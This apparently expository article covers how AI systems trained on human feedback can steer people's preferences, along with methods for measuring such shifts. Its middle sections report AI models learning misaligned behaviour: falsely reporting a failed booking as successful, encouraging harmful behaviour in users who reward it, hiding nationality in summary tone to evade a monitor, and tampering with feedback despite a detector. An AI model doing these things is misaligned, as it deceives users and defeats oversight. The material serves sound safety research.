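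As a precaution, a developer can record the overseer's judgment before she sees the AI's help. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance on AI, and it gives the developer an unaided answer to compare with the aided one. But Glickman and Sharot had people answer first on every trial, and those first answers still drifted. Although the overseer hasn't yet seen the AI's view of the current item, what she learned from earlier items can still affect her answer.

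Judging without an AI's help also takes longer. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators labelling emotions in text took about 50% longer without a model's labels, and agreement was only slightly lower. The researchers went back to showing the labels.

Asking people for their opinion before the AI helps them can also affect that opinion. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask before people wrote, because stating an opinion might have committed people to it. They asked at the end what people had thought beforehand, but the writing assistant had affected those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. On an unfamiliar question, a developer may therefore have to choose between asking early, which helps to create a view, and asking later, when the AI's help has already altered what people recall.

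Seeing arguments from both sides should make an overseer less likely to accept a persuasive argument just because nothing opposes it. Jain and colleagues tested a simple version in which raters saw one argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. This avoided the over-reliance that a single argument had caused, but raters were no more accurate than when they worked unaided. They may have ignored the arguments, which together were twice as long as the next longest kind of help. Jain and colleagues summarise earlier studies as finding that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

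Debate also has known weaknesses. UK AISI describes experiments at OpenAI in which dishonest human debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Cross-examination seemed to help with the ambiguity, but later experiments with people have not used it. On a question of values, both sides might also leave out the consideration that would have mattered most to the overseer, even if their arguments balance each other.

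The best results so far come from limiting help to material that people can check, such as the search results and quotations. However, raters then gain less when the AI is right. On sentences where it was right, they reached 79% with quotations, against 84–86% when they also saw its reasoning and verdict. For the question about messages, a helper limited in this way could report where the messages go and how often the calendar is wrong, without making a recommendation.

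A helper that states only facts can still persuade. The AI systems that beat the debaters did so mainly by supplying information, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human writing speed and length, it made about 12 claims, and its effect on attitudes fell by 4.2 points, to the level of debaters who had received extra coaching. Giving the rater less information should therefore reduce the helper's influence, though it may also leave out something the rater needs. Checking each claim won't reveal a biased selection, since a helper could list six true facts about missed appointments and none about the teenager.

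## Learning systems that gain by steering the answers

A helper may list six facts about missed appointments because a developer designed it to. Training can produce the same behavior unintentionally if the system earns more reward when people give certain answers.

Suppose the household assistant asks parents what they want and is rewarded for carrying out their answers. It can nearly always satisfy a parent who wants it to read messages, because the messages contain the changes of plan. It earns less with a parent who prefers to enter changes by hand, because that parent will sometimes forget. If the assistant also words the questions, it can raise its expected reward by mentioning missed swimming lessons, which makes parents more likely to say they want it to read their messages.

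In the simplest form of RLHF, raters finish answering before the system starts training against the reward model. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied systems that learn what people want while acting on it. Such a system can gain by steering people's replies.

### Two ways to earn more reward

Armstrong and colleagues call the learning system an agent. A *history* $h$ is everything the agent does and observes, and a reward function $R$ gives each complete history a score. The agent doesn't know at first which reward function is the right one. Its *learning process* $\rho$ specifies how probable each reward function is after each history, written $P(R \mid h, \rho)$. The agent also has prior beliefs $\xi$ about which environment $\mu$ it is in, and it chooses a policy $\pi$, which is a plan for selecting actions. The best policy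 maximises

$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h)$$

A policy can raise this total by producing histories that score well on the right reward function, as the designer hoped, or by producing histories that make an easier reward function count as the right one.

The second route is closed if the learning process is *uninfluenceable*, which means that the right reward function depends only on the environment. Formally, there has to be a rule $\eta$ that assigns reward functions to environments, such that

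$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

The agent's actions can help it find out which environment it is in, but they can't change which reward function goes with that environment.

A weaker property concerns averages. Let $e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$ be the average of the reward functions after history $h$, weighted by their probabilities. The process is *unriggable* if, from any point $h_m$ in the interaction, the expected result

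$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h)$$

is the same for every policy. If some policy can change it, the process is *riggable*. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

### One child, two parents

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child treats the answer as final. Banking is easier, so it pays a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, while medicine pays 1 if medicine is. The learning rule stays the same throughout, and only the child's beliefs about the parents differ:

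| What the child believes | Asking the mother | Asking the father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | Even odds, average reward 5.5 | Even odds, average reward 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Even odds, average reward 5.5 | Even odds, average reward 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
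| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker, reward 10 | Doctor, reward 1 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, their shared view is a fact that the child can discover by asking either of them.

If the parents answer independently, the child can't make banking more likely by choosing whom to ask. But the parents may disagree, and then the choice of parent determines the career. No fact about the environment could determine it in that case. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, a child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking, and one who asks the father becomes certain of medicine, so the same fact would have to be both "banker" and "doctor".

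With the third set of beliefs, the child picks its career by choosing which parent to ask, and it asks the mother. It would do so even if asking her carried a penalty of 1, because it would still get 9, compared with 1 for asking the father. But asking the father would have been better for both a committed banker (10 instead of 9) and a committed doctor (1 instead of 0). Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss like this on every possible reward function. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would make the best policy accept such a loss.

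A rater with a settled household rule is like the parents who agree, because any fair wording of the question gets the same answer. A rater with no view on reading a teenager's messages may be closer to the third case. If mentioning swimming lessons reliably gets a yes and mentioning the teenager's privacy reliably gets a no, the choice of wording determines the answer, just as the choice of which parent to ask does.

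### Losing at chess on purpose

Even when a learning process is unriggable, an agent can still gain by manipulating its reward, as a chess example shows. A coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and normally the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can press a button that swaps the rewards without swapping the sides. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is 50% whether or not it presses the button, so the process is unriggable. But after pressing, the agent is rewarded when its own side loses, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so its best policy is to press the button.

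Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, defined over a large enough set of possible environments, that gives the same probabilities for what the agent will observe and the same average reward function after every history. The two processes therefore have the same best policy.

So the theorem can't fix the chess agent's behaviour. An equivalent uninfluenceable process could treat the colour that ought to win as a fact fixed before the flip, and treat the button as changing which side the agent plays. Pressing the button would then always put the agent on the side that ought to lose. Under this description the agent hasn't manipulated its learning, yet it still throws every game. A designer therefore has to check both that the agent can't change the "fact" it learns and that this fact is the one people care about.

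### Learning from what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to follow the goal that someone will write and put in an envelope an hour from now could write the goal itself. If the agent is instead told to follow the goal that the person *would have* written had nobody switched it on, forging the note doesn't help, because a forged note is no evidence of what the person would have written.

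In general, the designer picks a default policy and defines the right reward function as the one the original process would have learned if the agent had followed that policy. The agent can behave differently from the default, but it can no longer gain by choosing whom to ask, how to ask or whether to ask.

The researchers tested this in a small grid where a simulated child could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1, and the father was closer than the mother. The default policy was to ask the mother, so her answer defined the right career.

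| Expected answers | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Its average reward by the mother's standard | Counterfactual agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Avoid both parents and take the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | Ask the father and follow his answer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
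| Both the same, either equally likely | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row shows that an agent can also gain by *not* asking. If the ordinary agent asked nobody, its learning process gave each career a probability of one half. It therefore valued going straight for the money at $0.5 \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$, even though it could predict that both parents would say doctor.

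The main drawback is that the designer must settle a great deal in advance, including the default policy and what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so this protection makes later corrections harder. The agent also has to estimate an answer that nobody may ever give. For the household assistant, the default might be a standard question written by the company. The assistant would gain nothing by rewording the question, but its goal would still depend on the company's wording, just as the simulated child's career depended on the decision to make the mother the authority.

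### Rating one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts with a personal assistant like the one in the family's house. If the assistant is rewarded for the user's satisfaction, it may learn to change her preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. The paper's remedy changes which action gets credit for a good rating.

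At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks for a rating of the other. Training then changes the probability of the rated action, not the one the agent took.

Suppose the assistant can send a plain reminder, which a parent would rate 5, or a flattering message, which she would rate 3. Flattery also puts her in a good mood, which adds 4 points to whatever she rates next. In ordinary training, flattery gets $3 + 4 = 7$ and beats the reminder. With decoupled approval, the good mood is equally likely to raise the rating of either action. If the assistant flatters her half the time, each rating rises by 2 points on average, so the reminder averages 7, flattery averages 5, and the original gap of 2 points remains.

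The general result has the same form. Let $k$ be the action up for rating, $\delta(k)$ its true rating and $c$ the distortion caused by the action the agent took. The expected training update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big]$$

The distortion drops out because it is independent of $k$ and the average of $\nabla \log \pi(k)$ is zero.

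The method therefore relies on the distortion being the same for every action the person might rate. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise their own ratings. A preference shift would often work this way. If the assistant reads the messages and convinces the parent that this is a good idea, the parent's rating rises for reading messages but not for entering changes by hand. Decoupled approval therefore works much better when a good mood raises all the parent's ratings equally than when the assistant has changed the parent's mind about one action.

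Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a three-dimensional game where agents collected apples. The feedback reached the agents through the positions of movable blocks, so they could tamper with it by pushing the blocks. Ordinary agents did so in 78% of episodes. The rates were 18% and 26% for two kinds of agent that learned from ratings of the actions they took, and 6% and 12% for their decoupled versions. When the researchers added a detector that penalised tampering, the agent learned to get past it and tampered in 84% of episodes.

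A neural network supplied the ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how well people could rate actions. People would have to judge actions whose results they never see, which Uesato and colleagues expect to be harder.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Steering can also take several steps. On Monday the assistant might ask a question that makes a parent think about missed lessons, and on Friday she might rate its reading of messages highly. Ordinary reinforcement learning can give Monday's question credit for Friday's rating, because it credits each action with the rewards that follow.

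Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that connection. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training rewards each action only for its immediate result $r^I$ and for an overseer's approval $r^A$, which is her estimate of how useful the action will be later:

$$\text{ordinary training: } r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_i + r^A_i$$

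Here $\gamma$ is the factor that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those in which each step looks sensible to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to control the current approval, for example by making a rater believe that an action will turn out well.

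In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, which its code passed while failing the researchers' hidden tests. Training with MONA produced better code, despite a lower measured reward. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them using only its summaries. The task rewarded decisions based on nationality, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries, making an English applicant's finances sound more doubtful than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. The model trained with MONA did not use nationality.

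The protection disappears if approval depends on what happens afterwards. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a separate, frozen copy of the model, the trained model again learned to signal nationality through tone. An overseer therefore has to judge the Monday question when the assistant asks it, before seeing how pleased the parent is on Friday.

A system trained with MONA misses good strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that baffled top players during its 2016 match against Lee Sedol and later turned out to be brilliant. They considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for much more capable ones. MONA also can't stop a system from gaining approval in a single step. The system still gets an immediate reward for flattering the rater or asking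 a loaded question that she finds reasonable.

### Does asking for information avoid manipulation?

A simpler proposal is for the system to ask the questions with the greatest information value, meaning those whose answers would most improve its decisions. Such a system apparently has no reason to prefer a yes to a no.

One objection is that the system might look for a series of questions that leads the person to accept something terrible, such as becoming a brainless, drugged pleasure-seeker. That answer would change the system's plans enormously, so the questions might seem very valuable. Defenders of the proposal reply that a predictable answer carries no information. If the system already predicts that the person will eventually say yes, it should revise its estimate without asking. A system that follows this rule can never expect its questions to move its estimate in a particular direction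 on average.

The reply works when the answer is evidence about an existing preference. But its condition on averages is the same as unriggability, which the chess agent satisfied while deliberately losing its games. The condition also doesn't protect a person who forms a preference by answering. From one answer, the system learns about her, she learns about herself, and she may acquire a new preference.

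Suppose a parent has no view on message-reading and is equally likely to answer yes or no. After a bland question, there is a 60% chance that her answer matches what she will want next month. After a dramatic question about lost children and stolen secrets, she is still equally likely to give either answer, but she becomes so attached to it that the chance of a match rises to 95%. Her answer to the bland question gives the system about 0.03 bits of information about her future preference, and her answer to the dramatic one gives about 0.71 bits. A system that maximises information about what she will want therefore picks the question that makes her more attached to her answer, although its objective favours neither view.

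Defenders also point out that a model fitted to labelled examples does not have to predict how its questions will change people. It can act on its current best estimate and accept whatever changes people make. It would then not deliberately search for dramatic questions, as long as nothing else in training rewards their effects. But the labels would still reflect any preferences that the questions created.

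### Models trained to win approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration with language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the trained model learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

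In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the users who rewarded it for doing so, even when they were only 2% of users, and behaved well with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change. Because the users were simulated, the result shows that training can produce this behaviour but gives little evidence of how often real users would reward it.

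*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) did use real evaluators, who had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long story. In one setting, they accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards, while the model's accuracy barely changed. The result seemed to show that ordinary training makes models more convincing without making them more correct.

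That interpretation now looks doubtful. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) reports that the training code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the story at all, so it could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check the answer.

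Chandna and colleagues reran one setting with full stories, a newer model and some other fixes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The cuts therefore explain much of the missing improvement but perhaps not the whole original result. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The rise from 41.0% to 65.1% is still poor evidence about a well-built RLHF system.

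Wen and colleagues' experiment may be more informative about questions without a checkable answer. Their model usually could not work out the right answer because a coding error omitted the story text it needed, so the main thing left for it to learn was how to sound right. A developer could fix that by restoring the text, but no text would settle whether an assistant should read a family's messages. A system trained on approval of its arguments about such questions might therefore have the same incentive to sound right even when the code works properly.

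More recently, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn more heart-shaped "Love" reactions. Users gave these to only about 0.1% of messages, often at the end of a conversation. In a live test with users, the version trained most strongly for hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, and a milder version received 9.7% more. The replies became more positive and bubbly, and strong training could produce repeated farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Both versions also scored lower on helpfulness and safety on the researchers' own reward models.

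*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on 15 versions of Meta's social chatbots, advises against training directly on predicted thumbs-up ratings. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. They also tended to give one to the chatbot's final answer but not to its clarifying questions, so the model that predicted their ratings scored long answers higher than questions. An assistant trained on those predictions could learn not to ask people what they want, like the simulated child who stayed away from both parents.

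The twelfth version of the chatbot also showed how a reward model can mislead developers. The reward model trained on user conversations scored the new version's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, which is unusually high. One trained on internal conversations scored them higher only 43.7% of the time, and the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta's developers now try to keep the rate from the user-trained model below 65%. This limits how far training can exploit the reward model's mistakes, but engagement is a poor measure of what users would want on reflection.

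Using several evaluators doesn't necessarily stop a model from exploiting them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a model on mathematics problems using the combined judgments of several AI evaluators. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, because the model found bad reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. Raters who have all acquired the same preference from the same queries could be just as easy to exploit.

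How much ordinary RLHF contributes to flattery is still unclear. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes mixed findings and attributes some of them to measurement. Researchers often count how many answers a model changes when a user objects, but this doesn't separate the force of the objection from how firmly the model held its answer. Training after the initial stage changes how firmly the model holds its answers much more than it changes the force of the objection.

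A common definition of sycophancy also does not cover the problem with the household assistant. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses the term for endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt reveals it. If the assistant has led a parent to like message-reading and then agrees with her, she may hold no false belief. None of these experiments measured whether real people's preferences had changed by the time they gave their ratings. They show systems learning to win approval, sometimes by harmful means, but they do not show a deployed system learning to change what its users want.

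### Changing people without gaining from it

In Uesato and colleagues' game, an agent that received its true rewards directly had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. It still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, presumably by running into them, and the better decoupled agent disturbed them no more often. Removing the incentive stopped the agent from tampering on purpose, but some accidental tampering remained.

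A printed questionnaire can similarly change a parent's view, even though it earns no reward and never adapts to the replies. Short-horizon training and decoupled approval don't prevent this. The counterfactual method may even build the effect into the goal, if the default policy is to hand out the questionnaire.

A system that gains from a yes will learn to use whichever wording produces the most support, so removing that incentive changes which questions people see. A company that picks a wording at random avoids this systematic push, but the wording it picks still affects the answers.

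## Measuring how far elicitation has shifted preferences

Suppose the company wants to know how much its query about the family's messages has changed parents' views. It has to compare different parents, since nobody can observe the same parent both with and without the query. It randomly chooses which parents on a list get the query, then asks everyone on the list the same follow-up question a month later. Apart from the query, the two groups should be alike on average, including in how many appointments they missed that month. If 55% of the parents who got the query favour message-reading and 50% of the others do, the query raised support by about 5 points. This comparison also avoids the artefact in the free-choice experiments because it doesn't sort people by what they chose.

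### What the average leaves out

The 5 points are an average, so the company can't tell from them which parents changed their minds. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) describes the same problem for websites. If half the users shown the old version of a page click on it, and so do half of those shown the new version, the change may have affected nobody. It may also have led everyone who would have ignored the old page to click, and everyone who would have clicked to ignore the new one. A query could likewise shift parents in opposite directions, and a larger sample wouldn't show whether it had.

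Kallus works out how large the hidden effect could be. Let $\mu_0(x)$ be the share of parents of type $x$ who favour message-reading without the query, and $\mu_1(x)$ the share who favour it after the query. The share of all parents whom the query moved from yes to no must lie between

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mu_0(x)-\mu_1(x),\,0)\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\min(\mu_0(x),\,1-\mu_1(x))\big]$$

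where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all types of parent. If support is 50% in both groups and the company knows nothing else, the limits are 0% and 50%. But suppose half the parents have teenagers, and the query lowers support among them from 50% to 30%. Among parents of younger children, it raises support from 50% to 70%. The limits are now 10% and 40%, so the query turned at least one parent in ten against message-reading, although average support stayed the same. The company should therefore record facts such as the children's ages before the draw, preferably from its existing customer records, since another questionnaire might influence the parents too.

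### When and how to ask again

A follow-up straight after the query will mostly pick up effects that soon fade. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. They made that choice immediately after the conversation, and the researchers acknowledge that it may reflect recency rather than a durable change. The researchers then ran a study with OpenAI in which people talked to an AI every day for a month, which tests longer exposure. A researcher also has to ask again some time after people have stopped talking to the AI to find out whether a shift lasts.

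Measuring preferences in a different format from the one used to elicit them helps because people can repeat an earlier answer from memory or habit. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects. After a rejection, neither gets anything. Players who believed that their choices would train an AI rejected unfair offers more often, even when this cost them money. According to WashU, the researchers' university, these players kept doing so after learning that their choices no longer trained anything. This shows that the purpose of a query can affect how people behave after the query is over. But the players may just have got used to rejecting low offers, so a different task would better test whether they had come to care more about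 fairness.

One experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) changes the task in this way. The researchers taught people to judge behaviour by a particular standard in one domain, then collected their preferences in another. A control group received no such training. The household company could similarly start with a choice between two assistants and, a month later, record which parents switch message-reading on. A new format also affects responses, but these effects should largely cancel out if both groups get the same format.

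Because the follow-up question is also a query, parents in the unasked group may form a view while answering it, and afterwards they no longer count as unasked. A company that wants results an hour, a week and a month after the original query therefore needs separate random groups for each interval, with each parent answering the follow-up only once.

### The Solomon four-group design

Suppose the company also wants to know whether talking with an AI about the assistant changes parents' minds. The usual plan would be to survey all the parents, have half of them talk with the AI, and survey everyone again. But the first survey may change the parents' views and how they respond to the conversation.

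The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed randomising twice, once for the first survey and once for the treatment. This creates four groups, and all of them answer the final question. Here are some invented approval rates for message-reading:

| | AI dialogue | No dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| First survey | 62% | 55% |
| No first survey | 54% | 50% |

The company can work out three effects from the table:

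- Survey alone: $55 - 50 = 5$ points.
- Dialogue alone: $54 - 50 = 4$ points.
- Interaction: $(62 - 55) - (54 - 50) = 3$ points.

If the effects of the survey and the dialogue added up, parents who had both would be at $50 + 5 + 4 = 59\%$. They are at 62%, so the survey made the dialogue 3 points more effective, perhaps because parents had already started thinking about the subject. A company that surveyed everyone first would have only the top row, so it would credit the dialogue with 7 points, although the effect on parents who did not take the survey is 4 points.

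*Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* (McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues, 2011) found ten suitable studies with this design. In one of them, Norwegian students reported whether they had used a condom the last time they had sex. Of those who had answered a questionnaire and then trained as peer sex educators, 70% said they had, compared with 43% of those who had only the training, 51% of those who had only the questionnaire and 52% of those who had neither, an interaction of 28 points. The Norwegian researchers thought the questionnaire had prompted students to reflect on their behaviour before the training. But the results included only 49 students who had received training alone, drop-out seems to have differed between groups, and the differences were no longer significant after a year.

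A study of cervical cancer screening among Cherokee women had the opposite result. Health education at home raised attendance by 13 percentage points among women the researchers had not interviewed beforehand, and by 6 among women they had interviewed. This difference was not statistically significant either. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that there were too few good studies to determine whether surveying participants beforehand biases such trials. All ten studies measured behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about preferences.

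### How many people a 5-point effect needs

To compare two groups with approval rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the company needs roughly this many people in each:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With rates of 55% and 50%,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 0.4975}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}560$$

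That makes about 3,120 parents in all. If a fifth of them don't answer a month later, the company has to start with 1,950 in each group. A scale from 0 to 100 would require fewer parents. If their ratings have a standard deviation of 25, about 390 per group are enough to detect a shift of 5 points.

The 3-point interaction is much harder to detect because it is smaller and combines the sampling error of all four groups. The company would need about 8,550 parents in each group, or about 34,000 in total. Many trials are far smaller. *Sports App Involvement and Core Literacy in Physical Education and Health*, a 2026 trial with the Solomon design, assigned 30 people to each group. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect a difference in a yes-or-no answer only if it was about 36 points or more.

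The analysis in the CBU statistics Wiki's *Solomon's four group design* starts with a test for an interaction. If the test finds none, researchers can combine the groups to estimate each effect more precisely. In a small trial, though, finding no interaction is weak evidence that none exists.

### Advice from health trials

Medical researchers have a related problem, since weighing people or asking about their drinking can change how they behave. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* (French, Miles and colleagues, 2021) describes 14 recommendations from the MERIT project (MEasurement Reactions In Trials). The main ones are to consider such reactions when designing a trial, to measure people as little as possible, and to use the same procedures in every group. The recommendations also include using existing records where possible and avoiding measurements that resemble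 the treatment. For example, people walk more when they can read their step count, so a readable pedometer is a poor way to evaluate an exercise programme.

French and colleagues expect the bias to be small in many trials and often safe to ignore. They recommend the Solomon design only when several warning signs suggest a serious problem. These signs include self-reported answers, strong social norms about the right answer, repeated measurements and a short follow-up. An alternative is a large, simple trial with no first survey, which relies on randomisation to make the groups comparable.

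A company that studies preference shifts has to depart from the rule of using identical procedures in both groups. In a drug trial, giving both groups the same questionnaire helps keep the effect of the questions out of the comparison. Here, the company wants to estimate that effect, so the first query has to differ between the groups and only the follow-up should be identical.

The guidance also discusses hiding from participants what researchers are measuring. People who wore sealed pedometers that researchers called "posture monitors" did not become more active. A company could disguise its follow-up question by placing it among unrelated ones, but French and colleagues warn that withholding information requires a good scientific reason and ethical approval.

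### Comparing returning and new respondents

A company that has already questioned all its raters has no unquestioned raters to compare them with. Long-running surveys, which ask the same people the same questions for years, handle a similar problem by recruiting new respondents. If returning and new respondents answer in the same month, recent events should have affected both groups, so a difference between their answers may come from the earlier interviews.

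The gap may also come from drop-out. If people who care about food safety are more likely to stay in a survey about hygiene, returning respondents will know more than new ones even if the first interview taught them nothing. Das, Toepoel and van Soest (2007), in *Can I Use a Panel?*, split the gap into these two parts:

$$R - N = \underbrace{(R - N_{\text{stay}})}_{\text{earlier interview}} + \underbrace{(N_{\text{stay}} - N)}_{\text{drop-out}}$$

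Here $R$ is the share of returning respondents who say yes, and $N$ is the share of new respondents who do. $N_{\text{stay}}$ is the share of returning respondents who would have said yes if this had been their first interview. Nobody can observe this share, but the drop-out rate limits how far it can be from $N$.

In 2003, 19.3% of people in a Dutch internet panel said they knew what campylobacter was (a bacterium that causes food poisoning). Two years later, 28.1% of returning respondents and 21.9% of new ones did, a gap of 6.2 points. But 18.8% of the original respondents had dropped out. Without assumptions about these people, Das and colleagues could only place the effect of the first interview between 1.1 and 24.3 points, and sampling error meant they couldn't rule out zero. They could also compare the 2003 answers of the people who stayed with everyone else's. If drop-out distorted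 the later answers by as much as these answers differed, the first interview accounted for about 5.9 points.

The evidence was stronger for a question asking whether people had heard of a pension foundation. Only 10.7% had dropped out, and the estimated effect was at least 3.9 points no matter how they would have answered.

Das and colleagues found significant effects only for questions about knowledge, not for those about attitudes or behaviour. This is somewhat reassuring, but their estimates were not very precise. For attitudes to Turkey joining the EU, the estimated effect was 1.8 points with a standard error of 2.25, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.6 to 6.2, which includes a 5-point shift. People also had settled views on some of these subjects, whereas a question about an unfamiliar AI system could prompt them to learn about it, as the knowledge questions apparently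 did.

Some psychologists expect repeated questions to make attitudes firmer, because people think and talk about the subject between interviews. Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas (2024), in *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes*, looked for this effect over four rounds of an Australian survey on social cohesion. Across 33 questions, people were almost as likely to become less consistent as more consistent, though their answers became slightly more socially desirable. Events in Australia could also have changed answers between rounds, so this is weaker evidence about the effect of asking than a comparison with new respondents.

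Asking someone the same question in three interviews can help show whether she has really changed her mind. If she changed it for good between the first and second interviews, her third answer should be closer to the second than to the first. If her answers only vary around a settled view, the first and second should predict the third equally well. Vaisey and Kiley (2021) report results from this test for 183 questions in the US General Social Survey. About 40% of the questions showed no evidence of lasting change, and most of the rest showed only weak evidence. Many changed answers therefore probably don't reflect changed preferences. When the test does find lasting change, it can't show whether the interviews caused it.

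### Repeated choices about kidneys

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied how people's answers change about who should get a donated kidney, a question AI systems might one day help to decide. In each comparison, participants chose between two hypothetical patients, each described by eight facts such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes.

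The study had up to five sessions, on average about 45 hours apart. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session, and the researchers reshuffled the facts and swapped the patients' positions so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. The results cover only those 404.

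For each repeated scenario $S$, the researchers calculated participant $i$'s *response stability*:

$$\mathrm{RS}(S;i) = \frac{\text{times } i \text{ gave her more common answer to } S}{\text{times } S \text{ was presented to } i}$$

The formula gives the share of a participant's answers that match their most common one, although the paper's text describes it as the share that deviate. Someone who sees a scenario six times and picks the same patient five times scores 0.83. On average, participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the scenario. They changed their answers less often when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient than when the facts conflicted more.

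Response stability, which resembles the temporal consistency test for AI feedback, ignores the order of the answers. A participant who picks patient A five times and then patient B five times scores 0.5, and so does one who alternates between them, although the first has apparently changed her mind and the second can't decide. The formula also combines repeats from the same session with repeats from different days. Comparing the two kinds of repeat would help, because changes within a session can't come from anything that happened between sessions.

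The second measure, *model stability*, concerns the rule behind the answers. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's 60 answers in a session. They then had the models from two sessions, $j_1$ and $j_2$, predict her choices in 10,000 random comparisons:

$$\mathrm{MS}(j_1,j_2;i) = \mathbb{E}_T\left[\lim_{\varepsilon \to 0^+}\frac{p^{\text{obs}} - p^{\text{exp}} + \varepsilon}{1 - p^{\text{exp}} + \varepsilon}\right]$$

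Here $T$ is the set of random comparisons, $p^{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree, and $p^{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree by chance. The small $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero when chance agreement is 100%. If the models agree on 80% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, the stability is $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$.

Model stability was slightly lower for sessions that were further apart, with a correlation of −0.12. Sixty answers give only a rough picture of someone's rule, so the models would differ somewhat even for a participant who never changed it. The instability still matters for developers, because AI models trained on each participant's answers made errors 16 percentage points more often for the 153 participants who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both.

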